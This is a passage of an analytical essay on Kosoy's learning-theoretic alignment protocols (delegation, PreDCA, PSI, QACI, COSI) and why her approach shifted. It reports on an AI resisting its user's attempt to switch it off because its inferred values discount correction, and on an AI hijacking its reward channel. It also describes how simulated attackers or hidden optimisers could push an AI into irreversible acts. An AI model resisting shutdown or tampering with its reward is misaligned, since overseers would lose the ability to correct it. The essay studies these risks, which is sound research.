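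In her 2023 text, Kosoy repeats the worry and leaves the answer unclear, but she points out that the AI must be unable to tell the crude simulation of Ruth from the real one. That is hard to achieve over a lifetime of observation but much easier over a few minutes, and the simulators need only enough time to get the AI to do something irreversible.

Soto suspected, more generally, that no procedure people could build would weed out all the attackers. An AI has to consider an enormous range of hypotheses to find the true one, and this gives attackers many ways to disguise themselves. A rough model of human thinking wouldn't help much either, because attackers could imitate humans as closely as the model required.

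Kosoy answered that she no longer thought a model of human cognition was necessary. She added that cryptographers also face a vast number of possible attacks, yet have protocols that resist all of them as long as the assumptions hold. Soto agreed that the variety of attacks alone doesn't make defence impossible. The comparison with cryptography, where such theorems have already been proved, shows that a theorem of the right kind could exist, but Kosoy was still hoping to turn her informal argument into one.

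### Optimisers in the update procedure

Kosoy's defence assumes that any hidden optimiser in the AI must be part of a hypothesis. The kind of AI she has in mind learns a model of the world and then calculates the best policy for that model. She suspected that only learning can create a new agent, so the agent would have to be in the model. In many current systems, learning and calculation are harder to separate. If such a system learns to estimate the value of each situation, she would count those estimates as part of the hypothesis.

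Soto objected that a real AI can't check every hypothesis in turn. It will use complicated shortcuts to decide which ones to consider, and an optimiser could be hidden partly or wholly in those shortcuts. The optimiser might steer the AI towards a hypothesis that describes Ruth almost correctly but leaves out, say, her concern for people in other countries. No single hypothesis would have to contain the optimiser's whole program, so a test that examines hypotheses one by one could miss it.

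Kosoy replied that the AI will use an algorithm that converges to the correct hypothesis with high probability, rather than shortcuts of unknown reliability. Researchers will have proved this convergence or at least have good reason to conjecture it. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms. She believes deep learning has guarantees nobody has discovered yet, so researchers could find and modify those or design a different algorithm.

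Soto said this resolved his misunderstanding. The answer is a good statement of what the protocol requires, but it makes PreDCA's safety depend on an algorithm that doesn't exist.

An optimiser could also attack by hacking the computer the AI runs on. If the attack requires the AI to run a dangerous program, Kosoy expected the AI to discard the malign hypothesis recommending that program before running it. She also wanted the AI to start with sensible beliefs about programs' side effects. Most programs don't hack the computer, so the AI shouldn't avoid running programs altogether, but it shouldn't assume that every program is safe either. This balance should be easier to find on a more secure computer.

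### Which part of the user the AI finds

Even if the AI finds the right person, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* asks where to draw the boundary around a human agent. Ruth's inputs could be the light on her retinas, the electrical signals at the edge of her brain, or perhaps only the signals that reach her cortex. If engineers attached sensors to her muscles, the AI might treat the sensors as the person.

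Kosoy thinks nobody should have to draw this boundary by hand. The AI searches the programs that the universe runs for ones that score highly as agents, and the program it finds determines the boundary. She says she doesn't know what boundary this would give for humans. Once the theory is more mature, she would like to combine it with brain science.

Soto had asked whether the AI might find people who don't exist. Suppose one program searches for a mathematical structure that satisfies certain axioms. A second program simulates a person who gets an electric shock if a computer finds a contradiction in the same axioms, and outputs whether the person screamed. If exactly one of the two searches succeeds, the first program's output reveals the second's. A universe that runs only the first program would therefore contain the information about the scream, and the AI might conclude that someone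 in that universe is in pain.

Kosoy replied that a person involves many computations besides the one that decides whether they scream. A universe that runs only the mathematical search contains none of the person's other thoughts and actions, so the bridge transform wouldn't find a person there. Soto accepted this.

Leake called PreDCA very promising, but she had a doubt that applies even if the AI finds the user. In a later proposal, she wrote that it is hard to predict whether the mathematics would capture a part of the user's mind whose utility function we would like. In my own example, the highest-scoring agent in Ruth's brain might be one that wants status and gives to charity to get it. The definition of the score doesn't exclude this.

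Her alternative, question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI), asks the AI to locate much less:

1. The AI sends the user a large file of random text, called the question.
2. The user thinks about it for a day and sends back a file with an answer. The AI does nothing in the meantime.
3. The AI then pursues a goal that depends on what the user would have answered to a different question.

The different question might ask for a utility function that represents human values. The AI predicts the answer, then predicts what the user would reply if asked to improve it. It repeats this until an imagined user says the work is finished and gives a formula.

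Like PSI, QACI relies on the user as they were before the AI could influence them. But the AI only has to identify two files and predict how one depends on the other, without deciding which computations in a brain make up an agent. The user, however, has to write down their values, a difficulty Kosoy wanted to avoid by inferring a utility function. Many imagined days of work may help the user do this, though a mistake on one day can carry over to all later days.

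### An AI that would not defer

In 2022, Kosoy named three weaknesses of PreDCA, including the definition of a precursor and the classifier for benign and malign agents. She had no concrete plan for the classifier. The agreement conjecture was supposed to make most of the classifier's work unnecessary, although the AI would still need to recognise users.

The other was that PreDCA is inherently "incorrigible". Once the AI is confident that it has found the right people, it will defer to them only as far as their inferred utility functions require. Suppose the AI has mistaken one of Ruth's habits for a goal, and she notices and tries to switch the AI off. It may resist if the inferred utility function puts little value on being able to correct it. Her protest at eleven o'clock can't change that function, because the function is meant to describe what she wanted at nine.

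Kosoy replied that the concept of corrigibility was so underspecified that a complete theory might dissolve the problem instead of solving it, and in 2023 she called the concept "not especially natural". She added that good interpretability tools, which let people examine an AI's reasoning, could reduce the danger.

Kosoy also made a more practical suggestion, to combine PreDCA with the Hippocratic principle. The combination should avoid some catastrophic mistakes caused by ignorance. But PSI has to infer the user's beliefs and values from the same policy as everything else, so a mistaken inference could also weaken this protection. This seems the most serious of the weaknesses she lists, because it removes the usual way of recovering from the others.

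### From PSI to COSI

In 2023, Kosoy described PSI as informal and outlined how it might develop. Researchers would first formalise a toy model with unrealistic assumptions, then work towards a model that one could build at least in a utopian scenario, such as one where everybody else stopped for 100 years. A real system would come only after that. Kosoy later presented PSI to potential funders as one candidate for a protocol that researchers could prove effective through the agenda.

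By 2026 the approach was called computational superimitation (COSI). No full statement of COSI by Kosoy, Appel or CORAL has been found, so it is unclear which of PSI's steps it keeps. The available source is a 2026 comment thread in which a critic wrote that very few people understand COSI's assumptions well enough to question them. The critic hoped that Kosoy and Appel wouldn't decide on their own that they had solved alignment and then build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

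Kosoy answered for herself and CORAL, adding that Appel might see things differently. She does hope to build a superintelligence based on COSI or a successor to it, but only under these conditions:

- The theory is much more developed.
- Researchers have reduced its assumptions to a simple core as far as possible, worked out their consequences in detail, and connected them to physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology.
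- They have also tested the assumptions on scaled-down models, using interpretability tools that come out of the theory.
- It is no longer feasible to wait for stronger evidence, because other projects are about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refuse to coordinate on a pause.

She welcomed criticism from other researchers and said that CORAL would support a global moratorium that also applied to itself. Without a moratorium, CORAL wouldn't commit to waiting for an academic consensus, which she expects will never come.

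The first three conditions would require answers to many of the objections to PreDCA and PSI. The fourth would apply in an emergency, when CORAL would have the strongest reason to judge that the evidence for the other three was good enough. Kosoy didn't say who besides CORAL would check that judgement.

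## What the record says about why the approach changed

No text has turned up in which Kosoy explains why she stopped working on delegation. The most likely place for an explanation is *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, but none of the three lines of research on traps that she proposes there involves an advisor. Her examples of protocols that her theory might help to analyse include debate and iterated amplification, both proposed by other researchers, but not delegative reinforcement learning.

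Kosoy does give reasons for liking physicalist superimitation (PSI). She knows of no other protocol with an account of robust inner alignment, and she thinks PSI doesn't restrict the AI's abilities much. When she described PSI to Petillo, she compared it with inverse reinforcement learning and listed problems that simpler versions leave open: where a human begins and ends, how to find one in the physical world, how to account for thoughts as well as behaviour, and how to keep the AI from changing people's values. Delegation didn't come up, so any account of why she left it has to be reconstructed from dates and from remarks about other things.

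### An insecure reward and an advisor who never slips

The most obvious possible reason for the change is the earlier approach's reliance on a reward signal. The 2019 theorem takes the reward function as given, and an AI that can influence its own reward signal has a reason to do so. This worry clearly shaped PSI. One of the dangers Kosoy mentioned to Petillo was an AI that hijacks the channel through which it learns what a person wants. PSI infers values only from the user's past so that the AI gains nothing by changing the user.

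It is less clear that Kosoy gave up delegation because of this worry. She wrote about corrupt rewards in 2017, a year and a half before MIRI announced the paper with her main theorem, so she kept working on delegation despite knowing about the problem. Her next two protocols inferred the user's values from answers and reports, which an AI can also influence. She seems to have left the problem unsolved in each protocol until she had a better solution.

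Another reason for the change may be how much the delegative protocols assumed about the advisor. In 2017 Kosoy conceded that no real human would meet her condition on corruption, and in 2021 she said that her timeline scheme assumed less about the user than either delegative protocol did. PSI seems to continue this move toward weaker assumptions. She told Petillo that simpler inverse methods treat people as perfect agents who know their environment perfectly, which she called "wildly unrealistic". She instead models people as learners, who may also learn badly. Part of this criticism applies to her own inverse protocol of 2017, whose basic version has an advisor who knows the environment.

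PSI needs less caution from people than delegation does, but more competence. Suppose Ann pursues her goals skilfully but has a tiny chance each day of making an irreversible mistake, such as leaving the gas on. Delegation can't use her as an advisor, because the sanity condition allows no exceptions. PSI should manage well with her, because her rare lapses hardly affect how well her policy serves her goals. Now suppose Ben never does anything irreversible, but has taken the slow road to work every day for ten years. Delegation can use him, because the slow road is merely inefficient and the agent can learn the quick one from the reward, whereas PSI may conclude that he likes the slow road. So the impossible standard of caution for advisors is a plausible reason for leaving delegation, but it doesn't show that PSI assumes less overall.

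### Plans that people don't understand

Kosoy comes closest to comparing the two designs in a remark about capability. She writes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that the AI in PSI is "optimizing directly towards goals in the world". It doesn't have to go through predictions or human understanding of its plans, and the protocol doesn't limit its knowledge, its methods or the size of its effects.

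Kosoy cares about this because she wants the AI to defend against a dangerous superintelligence that somebody may build. She told Petillo that an algorithm that does nothing isn't dangerous, but doesn't help either. The defence has to be better than people at modelling the world and making long plans, so a protocol that kept the AI near the human level would fail at its purpose even if it were perfectly safe.

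Delegation limits the AI to steps that the advisor might take. The agent can combine these steps in ways the advisor almost never would, and the advisor needn't understand or approve the whole plan. But the agent can't build something, such as the nuclear reactor, that a careful advisor wouldn't build without an explanation. Any irreversible step in a plan therefore depends on human understanding.

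One objection to this explanation is that Kosoy's remark is about competing approaches in general, and it fits her timeline scheme better than it fits delegation. In that scheme, the AI predicts what the user will report, and she had already conceded that such an AI might be unable to compete with an unconstrained one. She also lists three possible drawbacks of PSI in a footnote: the unusual form of the objective, and two adjustments to the AI's initial beliefs, one to deal with traps and one to deal with the side effects of running programs. These drawbacks may turn out to be small, or somebody may prove that large ones are unavoidable. Capability is therefore well supported as a reason for preferring PSI, but Kosoy never applies it to delegation by name.

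### What physicalism changed

Malign simulation hypotheses would also have been a good reason to move on from delegative reinforcement learning. Christiano's attack led Kosoy to the problem of Cartesian privilege, and in 2021 she and Appel listed vulnerability to such attacks as one of the faults of Cartesian agents. She doesn't discuss how the attack would affect an agent that delegates, but one can work it out from the algorithm.

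The delegating agent discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below its threshold $\eta$. In the 2019 theorem, all hypotheses start with equal probabilities. If the agent instead prefers simple hypotheses, and a simulation takes 100 bits less to describe than the truth, the truth starts with a probability of about $10^{-30}$. With a threshold of one in a million, the agent discards the truth before taking any action. In the hypothesis that remains, the simulators also control the advisor's behaviour. If the simulated advisor might let the AI replace itself with a program of the simulators' choice, the replacement passes the check.

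The check protects the agent only from mistakes that the true hypothesis would rule out, and only while that hypothesis is still on the list. Lowering the threshold $\eta$ to $10^{-31}$ would keep it there, but the theorem's limit on the number of delegations grows in proportion to $1/\eta$, so it would permit more questions than any advisor could answer.

Physicalism is supposed to remove most of the simulators' advantage, which is a reason to make the agent physicalist. But that reason doesn't rule out a physicalist agent that still delegates. Moving to inferring utility functions takes a further step, and the dates suggest what it was.

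In 2018, Kosoy compared four ways to convey values to an AI. One of them, giving it a complete specification of oneself, seemed unrealistic to her. Such a specification includes the person's whole policy, which her later protocols use. In 2021, physicalism gave the AI a formal way to look for the person's program among the computations that the universe runs, so nobody would have to upload anything. Kosoy and Appel had developed the theory mainly to describe agents that reason about themselves as part of the physical world. They called its ability to handle utility functions about unobserved things "an additional benefit".

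PreDCA followed in 2022. About a year after the physicalism article, Kosoy wrote that PreDCA "critically depends" on physicalism and was the most promising direction she knew for solving alignment. The order of events best fits the explanation that physicalism made a previously unrealistic option available.

This explanation needs some qualification. Attacks on AI systems were among the motives for physicalism, so the theory didn't come from a wholly separate interest. Superimitation also makes sense without physicalism if one assumes that the AI receives the person's policy, and Kosoy recommends starting the research with that assumption. Above all, physicalism gave her a new tool for changing her approach, but one still needs the older difficulties with rewards and advisors to explain why she wanted to change it.

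### How much really changed

The shift is arguably smaller than a list of protocols suggests. Kosoy's first inverse protocol already inferred the reward from an advisor's behaviour in 2017, so she later returned to an old idea with better tools. The inverse and reward-based protocols also date from around the same time, so it is hard to divide the work into a reward period and an inference period.

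Kosoy also says that PSI "is not the main motivation" for the agenda. She thinks the case for a mathematical theory of agents is much more robust than the case for PSI, and she expects the theory to be useful for analysing quite different protocols. PSI is partly an example of how the theory could lead to a full solution. In her plan, PSI is "at best second priority" until the theory is much more advanced. She says that even in the year she invented PreDCA, she mostly worked on regret bounds for infra-Bayesian bandits.

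All this shows that the programme itself changed little, but not that Kosoy's view of how to align an AI stayed the same. When Petillo asked whether she wanted to add anything, she brought up PSI as her concrete approach to designing an aligned agent. By 2026 she hoped to build a superintelligence based on its descendant or a successor, under strict conditions, and delegation has no comparable place in her later plans.

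### The theorems since 2023

The group's theorems from the last few years continue the older line of work. Kosoy's master's thesis, which she was already working on when she spoke to Petillo, is about infra-Bayesian linear bandits. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs. In the linear version, the options share features that affect the payoff, so trying one provides information about others. There are no traps in this setting, because every round offers the same options again. Kosoy lets each hypothesis leave the probabilities partly unspecified and bounds the regret of an agent learning under these conditions. She hoped the result would strengthen confidence in infra-Bayesianism as a theory of learning.

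*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), with Appel as first author, extends infra-Bayesian regret bounds to many more kinds of problem. It generalises the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how hard it is to learn about a problem while making good decisions in it. Kosoy calls the existing theory of these coefficients a nearly universal theory of regret for episodic reinforcement learning. She reports that Appel's version connects it with Garrabrant induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them.

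Another 2025 paper introduces *ambiguous online learning*, in which a learner may give several answers at once. Suppose the learner forecasts the weather, and the true rule is that it will rain or snow below 3 degrees and rain or be sunny above. Below 3 degrees, the learner can answer "rain or snow" and be right either way. If it gives the same answer at 10 degrees and it rains, the answer still counts as a mistake, because the rule excludes snow at that temperature. Otherwise the learner could avoid mistakes by naming every kind of weather every day.

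Kosoy connects this work with her search for a "frugal" language that can describe rich models of the world for which a computer can still find good policies. PSI would need something like this, as would any other practical protocol from the agenda.

None of these results is about inferring a utility function. Neither is the other work Kosoy lists in her later review of the agenda, such as Hanna Gabor's work on how several infra-Bayesian agents might reach a compromise and Ali Cataltepe's on computing time in "string machines", a candidate for the frugal language. Szűcs's research on hidden rewards comes closer, but there the designer specifies the reward function, and the difficulty is that the agent can't see its value. The non-monotonic version of physicalism changes which utility functions a physicalist agent can have but adds no theorem about how to find the right one. No 2026 theorem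 from the group on utility inference has turned up either.

We shouldn't read too much into the long wait for theorems about inference, because Kosoy planned to develop the foundations first. Still, the proofs so far have come from the part of the agenda that included delegation.

### What delegation supplied

| Protocol | Source of values | Role of the human | Theorem | Conjecture or hope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
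| Delegative inverse reinforcement learning (2017) | The advisor's actions | Acts when the agent delegates, and nearly always chooses well | The agent's loss vanishes if the advisor is sensitive enough to losses of utility | Weaker demands on the advisor would be enough |
| Delegative reinforcement learning (2017 to 2019) | A reward function that somebody supplies | Acts when the agent delegates, and never makes an irreversible mistake | Regret goes to zero as the agent becomes more patient, for a finite list of hypotheses | A diary would let the advisor follow the AI's work |
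| Dialogic RL (about 2019) | The user's answers | Answers questions | None found | Subjective regret and dangerousness can both be low |
| Timeline-driven learning (about 2020) | The user's reported chances of success | Works on the task and reports | The chance of disaster is at most $p/\phi$, if the AI predicts the user correctly | Somebody can build such a predictor safely |
| PreDCA and PSI (2022 and 2023) | A utility function that the AI infers from a policy | Is there for the AI to find | None for the protocol as a whole | Inferred utility functions are stable, and physicalist agents come to agree |

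Delegation was proven to protect the agent while it was still learning, and a correct utility function wouldn't replace that protection. In the $a$-safe and $b$-safe environments, a PSI agent that has inferred the user's values perfectly but has no sane advisor must still guess which of the two actions is safe, and it may lose everything on the first step.

PSI also has a computational difficulty, because it requires finding the policy that does best on average over all hypotheses. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy points out that when there are traps, even approximating such a policy is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. The problem is NP-hard even with only a few deterministic hypotheses and few states. The 2019 delegating agent avoids this problem because it plans for one hypothesis at a time and relies on the advisor to keep it out of traps.

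In 2018 Kosoy described delegation as a way to transfer people's knowledge to an AI "without hard-coding it by hand". With PSI, she expects that designers may have to shape the AI's initial beliefs to deal with traps, which sounds much more like hard-coding. The beliefs that the AI infers from the user might help it deal with traps, but nobody has shown that they would be accurate enough.

### Where the trap problem went

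Kosoy kept working on traps after she stopped writing about advisors. She had been looking for another explanation of how agents survive traps since 2018, when she suggested in a discussion of the agenda that learning may proceed in layers. Evolution explores the world first, then humanity as a whole, then individual people, and perhaps then an AI. Each learner starts with the previous one's knowledge and optimises harder, so it may know enough to avoid a trap by the time it is powerful enough to fall into it.

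A commenter objected that nobody has avoided nuclear war by trial and error. An agent that uses posterior sampling and thinks there is a 5% chance that nuclear war would be good overall will start one in 5% of its planning periods. Kosoy replied that the agent would presumably discard that hypothesis first, because its initial policy suits the likelier view that war is bad and would be losing value much faster if war were good. She was guessing at a rule and said it still needed a formal treatment.

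Kosoy's 2023 proposal of an "expanding safety envelope" has a similar structure. The agent starts with some actions it knows are safe. Trying them may reveal that other actions are safe too, and trying those may reveal still more. A theorem would compare the agent with the best policy that uses only actions it could have discovered in this way.

Suppose a robot knows that rooms A and B of a warehouse are safe, and it can earn a reward of 0.3 per step there. Through a window in B, it sees that room C, where it can earn 0.7, has a solid floor. It could earn 0.9 in room D, but D is behind a closed door, and the robot cannot tell from the other rooms whether D has a floor. A robot that settles in C has no regret by the standard of the envelope, but by the ordinary standard it loses 0.2 per step forever.

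An advisor who knew the building could have walked into D. The envelope needs no advisor after the start, but the agent then can't learn what only an advisor could have shown it. Somebody must also supply the first safe actions. Another limitation, according to Kosoy, is that an agent with a rich set of hypotheses can never be completely certain that the floor in C is solid. She hopes for a guarantee that applies whenever the agent's beliefs are close to beliefs that would let it properly discover safe actions.

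Her more ambitious proposal relies on metacognitive agents. Before sending a lorry across an old bridge, such an agent can simulate the bridge. Most programs do no lasting harm, so the agent can experiment with them freely, which it can't do with bridges. If it survives long enough, it can learn most of the facts about computations that it needs. These include what its own prior implies about the world, and learning this can bring it closer to the best policy on average. A few programs might do harm, for instance by exploiting a hardware fault, and Kosoy suggests that slightly randomising each program's code could help.

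Metacognition addresses the difficulty of computing a good policy when there are traps, but it doesn't supply missing information. In $a$-safe and $b$-safe there is nothing difficult to compute, and even an agent with unlimited computing power wouldn't know which action to take. Metacognition can therefore replace an advisor who is better at reasoning, but not one who has seen which action is safe.

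Kosoy's remaining suggestion is to look for algorithms that provably come as close to the best average policy as any efficient algorithm can. This is a standard way of dealing with NP-hard problems, but it would not supply the missing information either.

Metacognition is the most closely connected of the three to utility inference, because Kosoy also uses it to explain how an AI could surpass the person whose goals it adopts. In her later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she wrote that the framework seemed increasingly important and had not yet been analyzed in depth.

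### Delegation with an inferred utility function

An AI can both infer what the user wants and hand risky actions to the user, as the 2017 inverse protocol did. A PSI agent might still sometimes ask the user, since asking can raise expected utility, but it would do so less often than a delegating agent.

Suppose an AI is considering whether to release a new drug, which can't be undone. The release is worth 1 if the user would approve of the result and 0 if not. Doing nothing is worth 0.6. Asking the user first loses 0.01 in time, and the user will refuse if the release would be bad. If the AI thinks there is a 1% chance that the release is bad, releasing the drug at once is worth 0.99 on average. Asking first is worth $0.99+0.01\times0.6-0.01=0.986$, so an AI that maximises expected utility doesn't ask. It would ask only if the chance were above about 1.7%. A delegating agent with a threshold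 of one in a thousand still asks at 1%, because its list still includes a hypothesis under which the user would never release the drug. It gives up 0.004 on average but avoids the disaster.

A combined protocol would run into several of the old problems. The user would have to recognise a bad release, which again requires a competent advisor. PSI learns only from the user's past, so it couldn't learn from answers the user gives later. The AI may also be able to take actions that no person could, such as directing a thousand machines at once. For those actions, it could ask only whether the user approves, not what the user would do in its place. Some of the capability that Kosoy values in PSI would also be lost, since somebody would again have to judge plans before anything irreversible happened.

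Kosoy suggests combining PreDCA with the Hippocratic principle. The AI would then not have to ask the user before every risky step, though a mistaken inference about the user could weaken the combination too. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* still mentions the principle as a weak form of corrigibility that may be feasible.

The existing theorems don't cover a combination either. The 2019 proof uses the same reward function under every hypothesis, but an AI that infers values has to consider hypotheses with different utility functions. The 2017 inverse theorem allows the reward to vary, but it requires an advisor whose choices follow their values far more closely than most people's do. A theorem for the combined protocol would have to bound the damage from a wrong utility function and a wrong model of the world at the same time.
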